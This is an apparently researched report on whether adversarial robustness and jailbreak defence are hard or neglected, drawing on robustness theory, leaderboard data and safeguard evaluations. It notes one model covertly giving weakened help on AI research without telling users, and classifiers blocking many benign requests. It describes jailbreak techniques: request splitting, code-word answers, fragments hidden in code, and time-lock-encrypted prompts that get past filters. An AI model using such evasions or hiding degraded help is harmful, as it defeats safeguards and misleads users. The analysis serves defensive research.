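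McDonald and colleagues then compared models with different amounts of adversarial training. They told each model to ignore any text in a picture while an attacker altered the picture to make the model repeat that text. The instruction did not protect the model that had no adversarial training, but it made the model with the most adversarial training much harder to attack. More reasoning therefore helps once a model has had adversarial training.

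### Proposed reasons for the difficulty

Several theoretical results suggest that the difficulty is more than bad luck, though each relies on assumptions that real images may not satisfy.

According to Bunzel, Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the loss of ordinary accuracy is inherent and not a sign of poor training. Their proof uses an artificial data set in which each example has one reliable feature, which matches the label with probability *p*, and many faint ones. The faint features together give the label almost perfectly, but a small alteration can reverse them all. Any classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − *δ* (here *δ* is just an error rate) then has robust accuracy of at most

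*δ* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

For example, if *p* is 95%, a classifier that is right on 99% of unaltered examples can be right on at most 19% under attack. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right on 95% in both cases.

The proof holds only if the classifier has no other features to use. People recognise photographs accurately and are seldom fooled by small alterations, so real images probably contain more reliable features than the artificial ones. Ordinary and robust accuracy have also risen together on the leaderboard, which would be surprising if improving one always reduced the other.

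With a given method and network, though, a small gain in robust accuracy can come with a much larger loss of ordinary accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that training with larger alterations raised robust accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point and lowered ordinary accuracy by more than three points.

Zhang and colleagues, also in 2019, split the error under attack into two parts: images the network gets wrong even without an attack, and images it gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between two classes that an attacker can push them across. This split holds for any classifier, but it doesn't prove that reducing one part must increase the other. It lets developers choose how much weight to put on each part, and Bartoldson and colleagues used a training loss based on it.

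A third idea is that robustness needs more data. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that for two bell-shaped clusters of points in *d* dimensions, one example can be enough to classify ordinary points well, but robust classification needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of *d*. Photographs don't form two such clusters, but results on RobustBench also suggest that more data helps. In 2020 one network design scored 57.14% with the standard training images and 65.87% with extra ones.

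Bubeck and Sellke made a similar argument about size in 2021. A network needs about *n* weights to fit *n* noisy examples in *d* dimensions, but on the order of *n* × *d* if its output must also change only gradually as the input changes. The proof assumes that the network fits the labels more closely than their noise justifies, and that the data are spread out in a particular regular way. It sets a minimum size but doesn't guarantee that a network of that size will be robust. Size does help, but not by much. On the leaderboard, one 2023 network scored 67.31%, and a much larger version of it scored 70.69%.

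The problem could still be solvable despite these last two results, which concern how much data and computing a solution requires. Developers have become far better at supplying both since 2018.

The newest explanation is geometric. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied all the images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. They estimate that real photographs of a class vary in only about 20 of these dimensions, while the images that an undefended network confidently classifies as cats vary in about 3,060. Most of those images look like noise to a person. If the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, every photograph of a dog is close to some part of it, and a small alteration is enough to make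 the network classify the dog as a cat.

Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, though even the best were far from human perception. This is a correlation, and the sizes of the regions could result from fragility instead of causing it. Their supporting calculation also assumes the regions are randomly placed ellipsoids, which real regions may not resemble. If they're right, ten more years of small improvements to the decision boundary would not address the main problem.

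### Defences that failed when tested properly

Besides the theory, the history of failed defences is a reason to expect difficulty, and Carlini was involved in much of it. In his talk he explains that testing a defence ought to be easy. Training uses the gradient to adjust a network's weights so that the loss falls, and an attacker can use it to adjust an image's pixels so that the loss rises. So if a developer can train a network, an attacker can usually attack it in the same way. Carlini reckons he can tell within two days whether a defence for images works.

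Researchers still got it wrong repeatedly. Carlini gives the example of a defence from a leading security conference that had 92% accuracy on ordinary images. When he ran its designers' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%, which suggested the attack was moving in the wrong direction. He changed one character in the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Defences often fail this way because they hide the gradient without removing the mistakes. The attacker's search fails and the network looks safe, but the alterations that fool it still exist. Croce and colleagues therefore don't accept defences with random steps or with gradients that are zero everywhere. *RobustBench* also reports that almost all the defences in one large study were weaker under AutoAttack than the original papers had claimed. On the 2020 leaderboard, four published defences scored below 2%, including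 two from major conferences.

These failures support both explanations. The field wasted much of its effort by testing its work badly, so its nine thousand papers represent less real work than they seem to. But the failed defences were varied, and hardly anything except adversarial training survived a fair test, as one would expect if the problem is hard.

### The warning for language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including Carlini and Florian Tramèr, warn in *Position* that, given this history, research on attacks against language models may go through another ten years without meaningful progress, because these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image attack has a limit on pixel changes and a clear success condition, but someone attacking a language model can type anything, and nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" answer. Text is also discrete,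 which makes gradients less useful, so human attackers still beat automatic ones. Companies update their models without announcing it, and researchers can't always repeat one another's tests.

The paper answers four opposing views, one of which is that the work looks harder only because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues see value in studying real attacks, but reply that researchers who can't solve small, precise problems have little hope of solving larger, vaguer ones.

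Another view is that jailbreaks are easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because an image classifier must output "guacamole" for some images and not others, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb. The paper counters that the same knowledge can appear in many forms, and that an attacker can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions.

Some people think layers of imperfect safeguards will be enough. The paper accepts that such layers protect users, but objects that outsiders can't rigorously test systems that are complicated and secret. Such a system could still be safe enough, even if outsiders can't confirm it.

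The last view is that progress is already happening, since newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be true of typical attacks, but they say that performance against worst-case attacks has barely improved, and that researchers may not be able to measure it well enough to tell whether it has.

### What the number of papers measures

One argument for underinvestment is that companies had little commercial reason to work on adversarial examples. A network that mistakes a cat for guacamole loses nobody money, and Carlini says this is not a real threat. Gilmer and colleagues had argued in 2018 that the limits researchers set on pixel changes often don't match what a real attacker would do. Universities did much of the research, with modest equipment.

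The computing figures support this. The scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues was large for the field, with hundreds of training runs totaling over 10^22 operations. By the study's rule of thumb for language models, the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama took about 4 × 10^22 in a single run. So a large company could have used more computing than most of this literature by training one small language model. But according to the same study, even a year on 25,000 leading chips would supply only a three-thousandth of the computing that adversarial training needs to match people.

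The number of papers is also a poor measure of effort because not all of them are independent attempts at a defence. Some attack or analyse networks without offering one. Only six networks appear in the table of records, and according to Bunzel, every defended model on the leaderboard uses adversarial training. Much of the improvement since 2018 came from giving that method more data, better artificial images and larger networks.

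The lack of new records since 2024 is ambiguous for a similar reason. Researchers may be stuck, or they may have stopped working on the leaderboard, since Rando and colleagues describe researchers moving to language models.

Carlini raises the possibility that the researchers chose too hard a problem. The usual test gives the attacker complete access to the network and control of every pixel, but many real attackers have neither. The slow progress on this test is therefore less informative about a company that keeps its model private and watches for suspicious use than about one that publishes the weights.

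Adversarial examples look hard to solve, even if we heavily discount the research for weak tests and repeated ideas. Adversarial training, the best-supported method, has had several rounds of increased data and computing, and each improved results by a few percentage points. Nobody has conducted a sustained, well-funded search for a different method and tested each candidate as severely as Carlini would. Until somebody does, the evidence for intractability applies mainly to adversarial training and the cheaper alternatives that have already failed.

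## Jailbreaks: what targeted effort has achieved

Companies had little commercial reason to work on adversarial examples, but some have made a sustained effort to prevent jailbreaks. Anthropic deployed a new layer of safeguard classifiers in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed several layers of defence that July. The best safeguards of 2026 seem to result from more than a year of revision since then, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders can compare the models these safeguards protect with less well-defended rivals, and see what expert attackers still achieve against the best defences.

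### Why trained refusals miss unfamiliar phrasings

Wei and colleagues blamed part of the problem on safety training that doesn't cover everything a model can do. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) cites two later findings that suggest how this happens. Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that a common training method taught a model to bypass the parts of its network that produce toxic text, but left its knowledge from pretraining in place. Qi and colleagues argued the same year that safety training often changes mainly the first few words of an answer, so the model learns little more than how to begin a refusal.

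If that is right, an unfamiliar phrasing may never trigger the refusal. Broader training data helps, but it can't cover every case. Timm and colleagues collected 67 known techniques and counted over 100 million valid ways to combine them. So developers need either refusals that generalise or a second defence that doesn't depend on them. The companies with the most robust models have mostly invested in a second defence.

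### Why cost is a better measure than success rate

The success rate of jailbreaks depends heavily on which ones the tester tries. Adding a thousand useless attempts to a test lowers the rate without making the model safer. The rate also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Suppose one model fails on 2% of attempts, scattered at random, while another fails on 1%, but all its failures come from a single universal jailbreak. The second model has the better score but is much more dangerous, because an attacker can keep reusing that jailbreak.

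The cost of finding a universal jailbreak is a more relevant measure. On average, it equals the price of testing one candidate divided by the share of candidates that are universal. At $4 per candidate, finding one costs $80 if one candidate in 20 is universal, and $4,000 if one in 1,000 is. One can then compare this cost with what a lone amateur, a criminal group or a government could spend.

Cost is also a flawed measure because it depends on the attacker's skill and tools, and it drops to almost nothing for everyone else once somebody publishes a working jailbreak. Testers also calculate it in different ways. The GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed method for comparing safeguards across models.

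### Timings from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the effort of finding a jailbreak in working time. When Davies (2025) gave *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of the institute's jailbreak team, the team had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading developers. The talk gives the following approximate times for finding a universal jailbreak.

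| Comparison | Weaker case | Stronger case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | over 40 |
| One model: other harms and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Latest models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

Davies doesn't name the two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, so that time doesn't include discovering the attack. Some of the fortyfold gain may therefore have come from blocking attacks that were already public.

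The comparison within one model is better evidence that effort matters, because the model was equally capable in both cases. Companies had aimed their defences at a small set of dangerous requests, and those took 30 times as long to unlock as other requests. Davies describes the protected category as pretty narrow, though, and a narrow category is probably easier to guard. The same effort spread over every kind of harmful request might have achieved much less.

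Davies credits investment partly because the evidence for a rival explanation, model capability, is weak. When he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to recognize manipulation and stop falling for it. The Institute tested this with data from a public attack competition that it ran with the company Gray Swan AI. It compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found a weak positive trend. The summary published with the talk gives an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability account for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. Even that may overstate capability's effect, since the companies with the most capable models often have the most money to spend on safeguards.

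Other measurements support this. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026), part of a security company, found that the latest flagship models had average performance scores between roughly 38% and 53%, but their scores on its security index ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. In the August edition of its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4 Nano scored only 17.6% on performance but 91.68 on security, though a weak model may score well on security partly because it fails to follow a complicated attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, without its surrounding safeguards, the flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.5.

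So far, waiting for better models has worked poorly compared with working on the problem directly. Yet Davies's team had broken every model it had tried, and he thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it". Each time defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks, and he expects other determined attackers to do the same.

This also makes the timings hard to compare over the years. A defence that takes a team with two years' practice seven hours to break may be much better than one that took the same team seven hours when it started. Progress against an attacker of fixed skill has probably been faster than the timings indicate, but real attackers also improve.

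### One set of attacks, four companies

The best evidence about neglect comes from FAR.AI, a research non-profit that tested models from four companies under nearly identical conditions in June and July 2026. Timm and colleagues wrote 360 dangerous requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They then built 1,500 jailbreaks by combining 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500.

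Running every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers narrowed the field in stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. They tried each jailbreak on eight requests and kept those that worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They tried the remaining jailbreaks on all 72 requests in the domain and counted as universal those that worked on at least 75%, or 54 requests.

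The table gives the number of jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and the average cost of finding one by random search.

| Model (developer) | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
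| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Some human skill made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random combinations were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The domains most vulnerable to random search were also the most vulnerable to the expert's choices, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weak spots more efficiently.

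The last two costs are statistical lower bounds. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), so a patient attacker might eventually succeed. The automatic grading was also strict. When Timm and colleagues had people label 600 answers, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If such misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69% and not counted as universal. The researchers don't think this changes the order of the models, and missed jailbreaks are unlikely to explain a more than hundredfold gap in cost.

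FAR.AI turned these attacks into what it calls a Minimal Standard. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that prevent anyone from reliably getting dangerous answers with known or easily discovered versions of the jailbreaks. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails lacks protection that competitors already have in production, so its developer seems not to have applied an available fix. In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI concludes, "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology."

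That argument is mostly right for the published attacks. Its main gap is that the test counted dangerous answers but did not measure how often each model refused harmless requests. OpenAI admits that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards cause friction for harmless users. Google or SpaceXAI might have known what to do but disliked the friction it would cause. That would still be underinvestment if the friction is tolerable.

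The fix also takes time, because a company that started today could copy published methods but would still have to adapt them to its own model and test them repeatedly. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Google declines to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks on similar grounds, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Both could be right, since a company may be able to patch one class quickly but need a year to build a system that holds up against most of them, though Google also had a year to do so.

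There is some more direct evidence of neglect at SpaceXAI. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the company's safety address in October 2025, with screenshots of dangerous answers, and received only an automated response. The company may have acted on the report without telling him. When expert-chosen attacks were tried on its next models, ten were universal for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four domains. Timm and colleagues don't explain the change, but one would expect this pattern if the company had worked on biology and not on the other domains.

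Developers also dispute how severe such findings are, as Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has experienced. They have a reasonable point about this test, because the graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct. A jailbreak could in principle confuse a model so much that its instructions wouldn't work. Timm and colleagues reply that, in recent research, this effect disappears as models become more capable. OpenAI's results are consistent with that. With blocking switched off, its model solved 83.0% of the tasks on CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, under the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search had found, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak.

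### What expert teams still find

FAR.AI's test left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be especially effective against well-defended models, because they cost too much to run at that scale. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but the Institute had already found one that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried. That took six hours of expert work, according to Yellow's news report *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

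OpenAI then made a much larger effort for GPT-5.6 Sol, using the equivalent of 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks in the first round with the safeguards running, and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. Four private teams also attacked the system for more than a month, and OpenAI says it fixed the problems they found before launch.

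The Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact, and some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and writing code to exploit it. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the Institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

Carelessness is a poor explanation for this, because OpenAI had spent heavily, used several kinds of defence, invited strong attackers to test them and acted on what they reported. Neglect may well explain why some models fail against published attacks, but the difficulty of the problem seems to better explain why the best-defended models fail against expert teams.

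However, the Institute's testers had help that a real attacker wouldn't have. They could read the reasoning of the model that screened the answers and the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would have to guess why an attempt had failed and might lose their account for trying, so the testers' few hours don't show how long an outsider would need. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. By that standard, its safeguards could be adequate against amateurs but not against a government.

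The result is also specific to computer security, which is hard to guard. Some of the difficulty may lie in deciding what to forbid, because defenders look for vulnerabilities too, and OpenAI lets users do some of this work. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity.

A model can also have narrower jailbreaks that FAR.AI's test doesn't cover. The US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of one such alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks.

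### A theorem about filters

Ball and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect that blocking jailbreaks will be difficult. They consider a filter that reads each prompt and decides whether to pass it to the model. The filter must accept ordinary prompts and run much faster than the model. They require the speed because a filter as powerful as the model could be used in its place, and would then have to be made safe itself.

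Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard example, the puzzle-maker multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where *r* is a random number and mod *n* means the remainder after dividing by *n*. As far as anyone knows, a person who has only *n* must start with *r* and square it *t* times in succession, which extra computers can't speed up. The puzzle-maker knows *p* and *q*, so she can shrink the enormous exponent first by taking its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), and reach the same answer in far fewer steps.

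Suppose someone encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key, and hides it in ordinary-looking text. With a suitable *t*, the model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues prove that the filter can't distinguish such prompts from innocent ones, so it must either let the harmful ones through or block the innocent ones too.

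The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved, and that there are very many possible innocent prompts, which is surely true. Its main weakness as a guide to real chatbots is that Ball and colleagues prove only that some model exists for which every fast filter fails. The model they construct looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds. They concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses become real ones. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed to be a theoretical curiosity until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

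A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. It holds even for filters that run for longer than the model, but it assumes that an answer is harmful because of something hidden in it that no efficient program could detect. That might be true of a business plan whose bad consequences nobody can foresee, but it fits instructions for making a weapon poorly, because an expert can recognise those by reading them. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge.

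The theorems leave several defences open. A developer could use a filter as powerful as the model, if the expense were acceptable, or train the model itself to judge requests better. A filter could also monitor the model's internal activity, since the prompt theorem applies only to filters without access to it. Ball and colleagues' conclusion that judgment can't be separated from intelligence favours this defence. Timm and colleagues recommend classifiers that monitor internal activity while the model writes, and OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol include them. The Institute broke GPT-5.6 Sol despite these classifiers, so the prompt theorem can't explain that failure.

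### Models that anyone can download

Everything so far concerns models that a company runs on its own computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can retrain it and run it without any external filter. *Illusory Safety* (2025), another FAR.AI study, removed the safeguards from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 while preserving the quality of its answers. The same weakness affected some private models that customers could retrain through the developer's service, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. Davies reports much less progress against attackers who can change the weights than against those who can't.

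In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a downloadable model, without retraining it. Low-skill methods worked in 98–100% of attempts in every domain they tested, and a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the new one. DeepSeek could have tested for that jailbreak before release, so this failure looks like neglect. But even if DeepSeek had blocked it, anyone with the weights and some skill could have removed the protection, and the only known way to prevent that is to keep the weights private.

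## What stronger safeguards cost in helpfulness, computing and time

A safeguard classifier scores how dangerous a request or answer looks, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system blocks it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless requests.

Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a small error rate affects many people. Suppose 10 of every million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones will block about 10 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. If each wrongly blocked request costs a dollar in lost time and goodwill, blocking one harmful request costs about $500. That would be a low price for stopping a serious attempt to make a nerve agent, but far too high for preventing a minor harm such as a rude poem.

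The last few attacks are the hardest to catch without blocking harmless requests. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold until the classifier catches 99.9% of attacks, and the false-positive rate doubles to 1%. Out of every 11 million requests, the classifier will then stop one more attack and block about 55,000 more harmless requests.

A developer can decide first how many false positives to accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations. In terms of the earlier formula, they fixed *p* and looked for the lowest *F*.

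Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both takes a more accurate classifier. On a small scale, a developer that lowers its threshold is paying more of what Christiano calls the alignment tax, while training a more accurate classifier reduces the tax. In LessWrong's summary, paying the tax means that companies and governments accept the extra costs and hold a system back until it is aligned. Reducing it means favoring kinds of AI that are easier to align, or making existing kinds easier to align, until developers are willing to pay what remains.

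### How Anthropic trained its classifiers

Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on artificial examples, in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.
2. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers on both kinds of topic.
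3. Other programs translated and rephrased the examples or wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and a model invented new attacks.
4. The researchers fine-tuned language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

One classifier read the user's request. Another rescored the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), so it could cut the answer off midway.

The best-known result came from a prototype that guarded against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours looking for one. Nobody got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was far too much for practical use.

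Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. The new version refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also did better than the prototype on a sample of the participants' attacks, though the participants had designed those attacks to beat the prototype. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

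Better training and sensible thresholds therefore eliminated most of the extra refusals within one project, although the last drop partly reflects a narrower set of forbidden topics. The 0.38 percentage point increase is also uncertain because it represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the paper, says the increase was not statistically significant.

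The same post reports a public test in February 2025, in which 339 people attacked a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. After about 3,700 hours of combined effort, one participant had found a universal jailbreak. The search was easier than it would be in real life, because an automatic grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the test.

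### The 2026 successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described how attackers got past the earlier design. Some scattered parts of a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the request.

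These tricks also made the model's answers worse for the attacker. When the researchers applied two such attacks to difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The wide difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find versions that do less damage to the answers. The jailbreak that OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 Sol barely affected the model's hacking skill, which shows that this worry was reasonable, at least for cyberattacks.

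Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the request. This was more robust but needed 50% more computing. They then added a smaller classifier that screened everything and passed only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic, to the larger one. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal activity.

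The probe is cheap because the chatbot has already done most of the work. At each token it calculates

*z* = *W* · *ψ* + *b*,

where *ψ* is a long list of numbers that describe the chatbot's internal state, and *W* and *b* are values set by training. A higher *z* means the exchange looks more harmful. For one open model with 27 billion weights, the researchers calculate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

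The probe was harder to train than the formula suggests, because the training labels recorded only whether a whole exchange was harmful, while the probe has to judge an answer as the chatbot writes it. Ordinary training would penalise it for treating a harmless opening as harmless if the exchange later turned dangerous. The researchers therefore averaged *z* over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block, and gave the most weight in training to the points where this average was highest. Without either change, the probe let through more attacks.

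The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. All the figures are Anthropic's own.

| System | Added computing (earlier design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
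| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small and large classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

There is convincing evidence that the safeguards now need much less computing. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Refusals fell by about a third on the figures in the table, and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it. Anthropic advertises a larger drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper's small sample.

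The improvement in security is also less certain than it looks in the table, because it is based on very few jailbreaks. If the final system had been as weak as the earlier design, testers would have found 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions in the final system. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-classifier system either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

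### Whether the old price was a result of neglect

After Anthropic's work, part of the problem was no longer one of price. A developer that refused to spend 23.7% more on computing in 2025 had an understandable commercial reason. In 2026, a similar developer could cite only an added cost of about 1% and the work of building the system.

Some of this burden was probably avoidable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on linear probes, and the idea of combining several classifiers is even older. Researchers could have tried these methods years earlier if their company had needed safeguards that used little computing. But they had little reason to build them before chatbots became capable enough to be dangerous, and the probe needed a new training method to work well.

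General progress also reduced the computing needed. Anthropic used newer models for its classifiers and ran them more efficiently, and the updated large classifier alone needed a third as much computing as the one it replaced. Safety research therefore accounts for only part of the reduction, though that part clearly includes the further eightfold reduction from the probe.

The low overhead also applies to a narrow task. Few people have an innocent reason to ask detailed questions about making weapons of mass destruction, so a classifier that blocks such questions affects few legitimate users. But in computer security and biology, many harmless requests look just like dangerous ones.

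### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic faced this difficulty when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had classifiers for computer security, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic considered this a far better experience than a refusal.

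Anthropic designed the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

In a separate description of the security classifiers, Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
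- high-risk uses that professionals also need, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in
- low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other widely available models can already find
- benign uses, such as debugging and installing security updates

Anthropic meant to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. It also blocked a large share of low-risk requests as a safety margin, and some benign ones by mistake. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because one that barely gets past the classifier will usually reach something fairly harmless.

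In Anthropic's early data, the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% in the table, which is a share of requests. Suppose, for illustration, that every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering a classifier. Then 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.25% of requests, so the rate per request would be at most about five times that of the narrower system.

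Safeguards also affect some users more than others, which an average doesn't show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collected results from outside testers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that Opus 4.8 had stepped in on about 8% of the company's tasks. Fable 5 declined about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Vals AI, another tester, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and computer security.

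Vals AI also scored Fable 5 in two ways. The model got 75.14% on the company's overall index when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. On a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56%. The safeguards therefore barely changed the overall score, but a scientist who couldn't use Opus 4.8 would lose much of the product's value. These tests don't represent ordinary use, but they are better evidence about specialists than the company's average is.

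Users noticed the margin immediately. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the older model, though the question worked normally soon afterwards. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

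The angriest complaints were about a loss of helpfulness that users couldn't see. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model gave deliberately weakened help with some advanced AI research without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this affected only about 0.03% of traffic, but researchers objected that they could no longer trust the answers. The company apologised within days and made the limits visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

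### The revised classifiers

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's own testing, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model.

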